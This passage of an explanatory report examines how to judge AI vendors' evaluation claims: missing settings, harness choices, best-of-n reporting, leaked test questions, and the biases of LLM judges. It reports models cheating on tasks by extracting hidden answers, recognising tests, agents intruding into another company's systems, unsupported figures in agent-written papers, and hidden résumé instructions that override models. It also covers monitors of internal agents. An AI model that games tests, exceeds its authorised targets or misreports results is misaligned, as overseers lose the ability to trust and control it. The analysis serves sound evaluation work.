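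Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that a tester would need to repeat the test. For most tests, the only such settings are the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the maximum length of its answers. For tests in which a model acts over many steps, a tester also needs the harness, the plan and the limits on the run. None of the results from these multi-step tests included the plan or the limits. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%.

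These figures describe only what the database contains. A developer may have mentioned a setting in a footnote, but the software missed it. A score without a recorded temperature may also be accurate, though others can't easily check it.

For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers have no second score to compare. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same metric. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). In a broader count of all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%.

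Honest testing can produce some of the gaps counted in the 51.9%, so the figure does not measure how often somebody cheats. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and makes no allowance for chance. On a test of 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points, so two honest testers will be more than 5% apart if the model answers two more questions correctly for one of them. Testers also use different prompts, tools and effort settings. The count of gaps does not show which party reported the higher score.

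A gap between the vendor's scores and another tester's would start to suggest dishonesty if it remained when both used the same configuration and consistently favoured the vendor across benchmarks. Even then, the vendor might have made an honest mistake. Matching scores don't prove honesty either, because if a model saw the questions in training, every tester who uses them will get an inflated score.

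Even technical reports, the long papers that developers publish with new models, often leave out evidence that readers need to judge their claims. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviewed a random sample of 40 from 64 eligible reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only four stated more than one training run or gave the spread between runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while eight retested the other models under one setup. Only eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation. The reports made 73 claims that a design or training method was new, but only 19 of these came with a controlled test of the model with and without the new part.

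A hospital can accept some of these gaps because it wants to know whether the finished model is good, not which design change made it so. Copied scores are a bigger problem because an apparent difference between two products may come from how they were tested.

The review is itself an AI-generated assessment. Two language models coded every report, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation appears in the report, but no human has checked the coding. The first two models agreed fairly well on the counts of runs, copied scores and third-party tests, but 33 of the 73 novelty claims depend on the third model's decision. The sample also leaves out models with no linked paper, which are the least documented.

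### One model with several accurate scores

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward notes of its choice. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, in a run that cost $26,098, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, in a run that cost $18,817. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

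Both scores are accurate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. A company choosing between vendors might start with the 62.7% score, and one that will build on OpenAI's interface with those features switched on has good reason to look at the 99.9% score.

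Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but Sol ran in the Standard harness and Astra in a different one. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote, but the comparison spread without the footnote, and TNW admits that it printed the comparison too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

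OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its choice of harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the earliest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Testing Sol only in the official harness would have underestimated what customers could do with it.

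The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the tasks on which Sol cheated.

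| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each rule is defensible for some purpose. A manager who wants work done as instructed should treat a cheated task as a failure, while someone worried about what the model could achieve by breaking rules might be more interested in the last row. But METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the suite has few long tasks to base them on. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheated attempts also left several informative long tasks with no data. A vendor could have published any one of the figures and described its method truthfully, and readers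 would not have known that the other two existed.

### Choosing which results to publish

OpenAI changed several figures in Astra's announcement after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The page's score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%. All the published percentages for that test are consistent with a set of 41 problems. If the set is that size, the drop of almost ten points came from four problems.

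OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise and that it had changed the figures to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because the model, its settings and the grading typically change in the final days before a launch. Some of OpenAI's changes also helped Anthropic. Reuel and Hardy suggested, less charitably, that a company might rerun its tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

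In a note under its tables, OpenAI discloses one way it selects results, which is to report the highest score from any effort setting. An advance draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result for the "max" setting. The final 99.9% matches the result for "high", a lower setting that happened to do better.

Picking the best of several runs inflates a score even if the tester conducted every run honestly. If a model's scores are independent across runs and roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will average about 3 points above the model's true mean.

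$$E[\max(X_1,\ldots,X_{10})] \approx \mu + 1.54\,\sigma$$

The effect on a pass mark can be larger. Bad products passed the hospital's hypothetical harder test only 10% of the time. If a vendor could try ten times and report only a success, a bad product would pass at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and a good product almost always would. A reported pass would then raise the hospital's confidence that the product is good from 80% to only 86%, compared with 97% if the vendor had a single attempt.

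Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test several versions there in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that a company could get a higher score this way even when its versions were identical. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

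A vendor can also leave out an entire benchmark. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gathered 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which is only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Many of the other scores are missing for innocent reasons, since nobody would run every test on every model.

Which scores are missing can still be informative. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examines the main results tables of four vendors. The tables contain 20 of the 28 possible scores for seven benchmarks on coding and multi-step tasks. They contain none of the 28 for seven benchmarks on how well models handle long texts, including whether they can find information wherever it appears. The hospital would care more about the long-text scores, because a very long patient record may mention a blood thinner only once, in the middle.

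A missing score does not show that the model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that vendors often drop older tests on which the leading models all score above 90%, and that cost or commercial positioning can also explain an omission. The hospital can ask the vendor whether it ran the test and, if so, what the result was.

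Model cards, which describe a model to its users, also have gaps. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared a small sample of ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. The cards consistently covered data and performance but rarely explained security or privacy measures. Readers also can't assume that a model's next version will be documented as well. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited what developers disclosed about training in 41 releases from 17 model families and found that later releases did not consistently keep or expand earlier disclosures.

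Vendors have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous abilities. A vendor that wants to show its model can't help make a biological weapon would like a low score, and half-hearted testing will produce one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) looks at how developers describe elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Many reports gave some basic information, but readers may need more to judge whether better elicitation would have produced a higher score. The paper recommends that developers announce in advance which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. Developers could still revise their interpretation later, but readers would be able to see the change.

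### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions or something close to them. *The Benchmark Trap* warns that developers can get much the same effect as memorisation by choosing training examples that closely resemble the test. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a company did this deliberately.

Testing a model on new questions can partly check whether leaked questions raised its score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the older vulnerabilities might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leaked questions may explain part of these drops, but the newer vulnerabilities may also have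 been harder. In either case, 39% is the better guide for a buyer who wants to know how Astra handles new vulnerabilities.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. This undermines claims about good behaviour, because a model might behave well only when it believes somebody is checking. METR observed Sol reasoning extensively about its test environment, which is evidence that Sol recognised the test but not that it behaved any better as a result. Sol cheated quite openly, and METR found this reassuring in one respect, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR might become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

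One of Astra's best results is difficult to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Astra may be better behaved, but it would get the same score if it had recognised the test. One way to check is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, based on tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

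A hospital has less reason to worry about this. A drafting system that uses its full ability to list every medicine in a test will presumably do the same on the ward, though the ward's records may be more difficult.

### Why a vendor's word can still count

The vendor has the best access to its own system. It can turn off the safeguards, read the private reasoning, search its internal logs and rerun a test as often as it likes. For its test of Sol, METR depended on OpenAI for the raw reasoning and details of incidents inside the company. The vendor also knows how to get good performance from its model. The ARC-AGI-3 harness episode shows how much an outsider's default settings can understate that performance.

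A vendor may also be liable for what it publishes. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if a developer's model card had to be consistent with its usage policy and licence.

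The threat of liability adds most to the reliability of specific statements. If a vendor writes that its system omitted a medicine in four of 2,000 test drafts, a court could compare that figure with the test records. A claim of "industry-leading accuracy" would be much harder for a court to check.

Vendors sometimes publish unfavorable results about their own models. OpenAI's table shows Astra scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI also published the 39.0% on newer vulnerabilities and the decline in its ability to monitor Astra's reasoning.

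A vendor's admission of a fault is stronger evidence than its praise for its own system, because it has little reason to invent a fault. American courts accept certain second-hand statements as evidence for a similar reason: people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the drafting system often misses medicines in very long records, and that vendors admit such a fault in 20% of the cases where it exists and in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. An admission is then 20 times as likely if the fault is real, which is a likelihood ratio of 20, and it raises the hospital's estimate from 20% to 83%. In the hospital's earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio for a favourable summary was only about 1.4.

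Some apparent admissions don't deserve this weight. A vendor loses little by admitting something already public, such as a rival's lead on an open leaderboard. OpenAI's statement that Astra has reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a warning, but it also advertises a very capable model. A vendor might also admit a small fault to make the rest of its summary more believable. The hospital should therefore give the extra weight only to the admitted fault, not to the scores reported alongside it.

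A summary's failure to mention a fault, however, is weak evidence that the fault is absent. On the same figures, vendors don't mention 80% of the faults that exist, so if the vendor's summary doesn't mention long records, the hospital's estimate should fall only from 20% to about 17%.

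## When an AI system writes the assessment

Two of the four documents in the hospital's file depend on an AI assessor. An LLM judge scored the drafts behind the vendor's 96% figure, and a chatbot wrote the purchasing office's review. These jobs go wrong in different ways. People generally use AI assessors to score outputs, search for failures, summarise evidence or state an overall conclusion.

Scoring is the easiest of these jobs to check. People who know the right answers mark a sample of the same outputs, and comparing their marks with the judge's shows how often the judge passes bad outputs and fails good ones. The usual danger is a bias that affects every score, such as a preference for long answers, and scoring more outputs does not remove it.

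When an AI system searches thousands of drafts for failures, anyone can confirm a reported failure by opening the draft. Misses are harder to count because nobody reads the drafts the search didn't flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that an LLM judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions for real customers detected roughly a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. A tester can find out what a search misses by planting known failures or having people read a random sample of the drafts it didn't flag.

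A reader can check a summary by tracing each statement to its source. This catches both false statements and correct figures attached to the wrong thing, which are common. It doesn't catch omissions, which the reader can find only by starting from the source documents.

An overall conclusion, such as "suitable with routine oversight", is the hardest to check because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with. A tester can still change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. The hospital could give its chatbot the same documents with the accuracy score cut from 96% to 70%. If the chatbot still recommended the product, the recommendation evidently didn't depend on the score. The system may also give sensible reasons that had little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

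### What happens when the judge changes

If a vendor reports 96% for version 3.1 and 97% for version 3.2, the product may have improved, or the vendor may have switched to a different judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters by having eight judges from two families assess the same answers. Four were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of a commercial model, MiniMax M2 to M2.7.

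The judges assessed answers from four datasets that already had human verdicts. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. PandaLM supplied 894 pairs on a broad range of tasks, and Chatbot Arena supplied 1,997 pairs that members of the public had voted on. The fourth dataset has 200 answers to technical questions, which the judges graded one at a time on a three-level scale.

Yang and colleagues found that replacing an AI judge with a bigger or newer model seldom made it reliably more accurate. They compared each model with the next in its family on every dataset and corrected for the number of comparisons. Only two of the 18 upgrades they tested for significance brought a reliable gain. Both gains came from the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also helped on Chatbot Arena. None of the nine MiniMax upgrades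 made a significant difference. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%.

No judge was best on every dataset either. Two models from other companies, which Yang and colleagues added for reference, led on three of the datasets, and MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM. A buyer who learns only that a vendor used "a state-of-the-art judge" therefore knows little about how well the judge performed on this task.

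The stronger judges were still biased, though less so. When the testers reversed the order of the two answers in each LLMBar pair, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest judges in the study, still changed 14.7%. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders, so order alone would make about 7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts wrong on average. A tester who always lists one product second could raise or lower that product's score without anyone noticing. Adding harmless padding to an answer also swayed the smallest model in about 55% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%.

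The software around a judge can change the results too. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But when the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Some of the gain may have come from correcting these default votes, but nobody can work out how much because the software saved neither the raw responses nor a record of which ones it had failed to read. Because of this, Yang and colleagues propose a minimal audit trail for any report that relies on an LLM judge.

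| What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Number of valid examples, number of readable verdicts, treatment of ties | Comparing judges on different sets of examples |
| Share of verdicts the software could read, and what it recorded for the rest | Mistaking a software effect for a change in accuracy |
| Results with the answers reversed and with padding added | Ranking products by position or length |
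| For a panel of judges, its size and how far its members' errors coincide | Overestimating the benefit of voting |
| For a debate, the raw responses, reading failures and verdicts in each round | Crediting the debate with changes the software made |
| Paired significance tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, and uncertainty ranges | Claiming an improvement that chance could explain |

A buyer would also want the judge's exact version and instructions. None of this is expensive for a vendor, which already has most of the records. If the vendor has changed its judge, the hospital can ask it to rescore the old version's drafts with the new judge. If version 3.1 now also scores 97%, the product has probably not improved.

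The study covers two families of judges and a few prompts, and doesn't include the most capable models of late 2026. A newer judge might change fewer verdicts under reversal. The reversal test requires only a second run, so there is little reason to assume a judge would pass when a vendor can check.

### Correcting a judge's count

The earlier estimate of five omissions in 1,000 drafts allowed for the judge's misses but assumed it raised no false alarms. Epidemiologists face both kinds of error when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

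The correction uses two error rates. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it clears. (Lee and colleagues count correct answers instead of failures, which swaps the two names.) Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 drafts. In earlier tests against human reviewers, it caught 70% of real failures and cleared 97% of good drafts. The flags include real failures that the judge caught and good drafts that it flagged by mistake. If $\pi$ is the true failure rate, then

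$$0.06 = 0.70\,\pi + 0.03\,(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.06 + 0.97 - 1}{0.70 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.67} \approx 4.5\%.$$

So about 448 of the 10,000 drafts have a real failure. The judge caught 313 of them, missed 135, and also flagged 287 good drafts. The raw figure of 6% is fairly close to the true rate of about 4.5%, but only because the missed failures partly cancel the false alarms. Only 52% of the flags are right, so the hospital could not treat any single flag as proof of an error.

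The answer depends heavily on the specificity, because most drafts are good and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

| Good drafts the judge clears | Estimated true failure rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2% | 85% |
| 97% | 4.5% | 52% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 94% | 0% | None |

At 94% specificity, the judge would flag 6% of drafts even if all of them were perfect, so the estimated failure rate falls to zero. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which suggests that one of the inputs is wrong or that the result is partly due to chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend items from a catalogue, three of the four corrected figures for one catalogue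 were negative. The specificity for that catalogue depended on only three labelled examples, and the paper keeps the uncorrected rates as its main result.

Telling a specificity of 97% from one of 94% takes many labelled drafts. If the judge cleared 97 of 100 good drafts in the earlier tests, the 95% confidence interval for its true specificity would be about 92% to 99%, which covers every row of the table. If it cleared 970 of 1,000, the interval would be roughly 95.7% to 97.9%, and the estimated failure rate would lie between about 2.7% and 5.7%, even if the other inputs were exact. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the total uncertainty, including the part that comes from the human-labelled sample. A vendor can make the sampling error in the flag rate tiny by scoring a million drafts, but that would not reduce the uncertainty about its judge's error rates.

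The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new drafts as it had in the earlier tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and apply the result to another's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is also the denominator of the formula. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

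On biology questions, a judge called Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model but only 0.09 on answers from another, where 0 is no better than a coin toss. The correction divides by this score, so a score near zero magnifies any error in the inputs. Using the judge's error rates from one model to correct results for the other can also reverse a comparison. In one biology case, Fiedler found that the corrected estimate put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judges were more consistent and the estimates were more reliable. So the hospital should be wary of error rates that the vendor measured on a different product, or on its own product before a major update.

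Counting this judge's flags would be nearly useless for checking whether a product meets the hospital's own limit of one bad draft in 200, or 0.5%. The judge would flag 3.3% of drafts from a product exactly at that limit and 3.0% from a perfect product. No one is likely to know the judge's specificity well enough to tell the two products apart.

If pharmacists read the flagged drafts, however, they don't need to know the judge's specificity. In the first example, they would read 600 drafts and confirm 313 failures. Dividing 313 by the judge's 70% detection rate gives about 447 failures in total, which matches the formula apart from rounding, and false alarms no longer distort the estimate. It still depends on the 70%, which someone has to measure on failures like the ones the product makes.

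### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results. Their reports may look like ordinary scientific papers, but readers seldom see the code and logs behind them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tackled 15 open research problems. The benchmark's LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each of the 135 papers four times, and only 21 passed its check for research integrity.

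The researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place, although people often describe such failures as fabrication. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' own files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, 158 had proper support, and 53 were unsupported. Of those 53, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, but they were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value and never saved it. The four-in-five estimate adjusts for how the researchers chose the sample.

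One agent mistakenly reported that its method increased the size of a quantum computation by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds a step had taken. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or credited the proposed method with a result from the method it was supposed to beat. A summary for the hospital would make the same kind of mistake if it presented a 96% result measured on the discharge letters of healthy patients as the result for patients on many medicines.

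A check that only searched the files for the reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on the stored result. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be properly supported. But the program certified only about a third of the supported numbers. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were supported, so a reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong.

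They also gave an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence the annotators saw. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. All 19 were real values from the wrong source. In cases not used for tuning, the program and the LLM both accepted 52 numbers, and they were right about 51. A company reading an AI-written report could divide the work the same way, using a simple program to certify what it can and an LLM to sort the rest for a person to read. This works only if the company can get the result files as well as the report.

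The benchmark's integrity pass rate depended on which model graded the papers. Astra was consistent with itself, and its four gradings agreed unanimously on 90% of the individual criteria. But when the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, and Claude was more lenient on seven of them. Both ranked the agents' vendors in the same order, so the choice of judge affected the ranking less than the pass rate.

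Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it isn't known which judge was closer to what an expert would decide. The second judge also ran in different software with different access to the files, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone deciding whether an AI-written paper is sound enough to act on has some reason for concern, because the answer may depend on which judge the benchmark used.

### Conclusions and the reasons given for them

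Employers use LLMs to decide which job applicants a recruiter should consider, which requires the model to weigh a lot of evidence and reach one conclusion. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in *Can AI Judge You?*. They started with a résumé that met every requirement and made versions with one to three required qualifications missing or one to three desirable ones added. A sensible assessor should not rate a résumé higher after a required qualification is removed.

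The form of the question made a large difference. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72 out of 100 and a version without three required qualifications 59.5. When asked only whether to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted every version every time. The score was more informative, but it is only useful with a cut-off. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models, so a score of 65 could mean "shortlist" from one model and "reject" from another.

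In another test, similar to the hospital's problem with missing medicines, the models classified particular qualifications as present or absent in each résumé. All four reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added, but their success at detecting missing ones ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A judge with that weakness would reliably confirm the medicines listed in a discharge letter but often miss that one had been left out.

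Order also mattered when the models had to choose between two résumés. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Names had no statistically significant effect overall, though some individual scores differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé with two qualifications missing a score of 55 under one surname and 78 under another.

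In a second experiment, Roy and colleagues hid instructions to the model inside the résumés. Without protection, three of the four models often obeyed them. Warning the model and marking the résumé text as untrusted greatly reduced this in two models, but one kept complying. The hospital's chatbot was exposed to the same attack because it read documents that an interested party had written. A vendor could hide an instruction to the chatbot in white text in its brochure, and the purchasing office would not see it.

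Reading a model's reasons protects against manipulation less than it seems to. The researchers studied attempts to change a decision through a hidden instruction or a user without the authority to override the rules. In all 93 cases where the attempt succeeded, the model's justification contained a new error or contradiction, compared with eight of the 2,098 cases where it failed. In one successful attempt, the model reversed its finding that a candidate did not meet the requirements and wrote an explanation to match. Comparing that explanation with the résumé would have revealed the error, but nothing in the explanation alone looked wrong.

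The résumés were synthetic, and the study can't show whether the models would choose people who do the job well. It does give deployers an easy way to test any AI system that states conclusions. They can remove information that should affect the conclusion and see whether it changes, then do the same check after altering a detail that should make no difference, such as the order.

### Developers that use their own models as assessors

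AI developers can use their own models as cheap assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and Anthropic says the AI "leads". Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

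Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built the index by examining internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic notes in its own post that its models made the ratings. Claude was therefore rating how much Claude had done. Slack messages seldom state who was in charge of a task, so the rater must often have had to judge whether Claude "collaborates" or "leads", and the headline figure depends on where it drew that line. If the rater had labelled one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true figure would be about 19%.

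If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, and Claude was already doing a lot of AL3 work in February, frequent wrong promotions should have pushed the February figure well above 1%. So the rise is probably real, though the exact level in August is less certain. Borderline tasks may also have become more common as Claude took on more of the work, which would make August's tasks harder to rate than February's.

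It is unclear whether Anthropic's interest would bias the number upward or downward. A high figure makes Claude look capable, but it also supports the company's warnings about how fast AI is advancing. Either way, Anthropic could measure the rater's error by having people classify a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, with extra cases near the border between AL3 and AL4. The formula from the previous example would then give a corrected figure.

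Anthropic also uses AI systems to monitor the roughly 30,000 agents that do research and engineering on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August. Because the monitor blocks so few actions, it raises very few false alarms, but the block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Around 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person, so AI systems choose which transcripts people see.

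A model that assesses its own maker's products might favour them. Earlier research, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, found that language models can recognise and prefer their own writing. Their benchmark is a natural place to look for this bias because Astra graded 15 papers by agents that ran on Astra. It passed 11 of them, the best result of any agent. But Claude, which is made by a rival company, also found OpenAI's papers the cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead.

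Claude was more lenient than Astra towards every vendor's agents, and in percentage points it was most lenient towards Anthropic's. Anthropic's agents failed 16.7% of criteria when Astra graded them and 8.1% when Claude did, a drop of 8.6 points. For OpenAI's agents the rate fell by 2.2 points, from 3.5% to 1.3%. The larger drop for Anthropic's agents does not by itself show bias, because OpenAI's failure rate was too low to fall by 8.6 points, and in proportion it fell slightly more than Anthropic's. The difference between vendors was not statistically significant, but with only 30 papers the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

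Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its staff, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators would be well placed to classify the sample of tasks. The other obvious option is to ask the staff who did the work, but people are not always good at this either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and concluded that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the survey's framing, and METR's own earlier finding that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

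### When an AI assessor is the better choice

Human assessors disagree with each other and with themselves. In the study of misattributed numbers, one annotator labelled 20 numbers a second time without seeing the earlier labels, and gave the same label only 75% of the time. Two annotators working separately agreed on 94% of another set, but only after one had corrected four labels following a consistency check with an AI assistant. In Roy and colleagues' study, 15 experts agreed with the intended ranking of the résumés 81% of the time on average.

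An AI judge sometimes comes closer to the human consensus than people do. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On PandaLM, people scored 0.92 and the best judge scored 0.75, but on the technical answers, people scored 0.56 and the best judge scored 0.62. Rejecting that judge for its mistakes would be unreasonable if the work then went to people who make more.

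Human error also affects the tests used to validate a judge. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so if the people are wrong, a judge's measured "errors" will include cases where it was right. The way testers collect the labels can also bias them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls their labels towards it. The hospital is in a fairly good position because whether a letter omits a change of medicine is mostly a matter of record, and two pharmacists who check the record independently can usually settle it.

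When human labels are scarce, testers can use them to measure a judge's error rates and then let the judge score a huge number of outputs, or they can skip the judge and label a random sample of outputs directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the first option gives the more precise estimate. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect outputs, it must be more than about 85% accurate even in the most favourable case, when half of all outputs are bad. The required accuracy rises as failures become rarer. Using a judge that is 97% accurate gives the more precise estimate only if the failure rate is above roughly 3.4%, which is far above the hospital's limit.

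Lee and colleagues tried seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that none was good enough to beat direct human labelling. On an easier benchmark, even a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was good enough. As judges improve, they may become good enough for some harder tasks.

When failures are rare, an AI system is often more useful for finding them than for counting them. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 drafts from a trial and 50 of them are bad, which puts the product exactly at the limit. The judge from the earlier example would flag about 334 drafts, 35 of which would be missing a medicine or have one wrong. Pharmacists who read those 334 would find all 35, but they could expect to find only one or two by reading 334 drafts at random. The hospital would still need to measure the judge's detection rate, perhaps by deleting medicines from good drafts, although artificial omissions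 may be easier to spot than natural ones.

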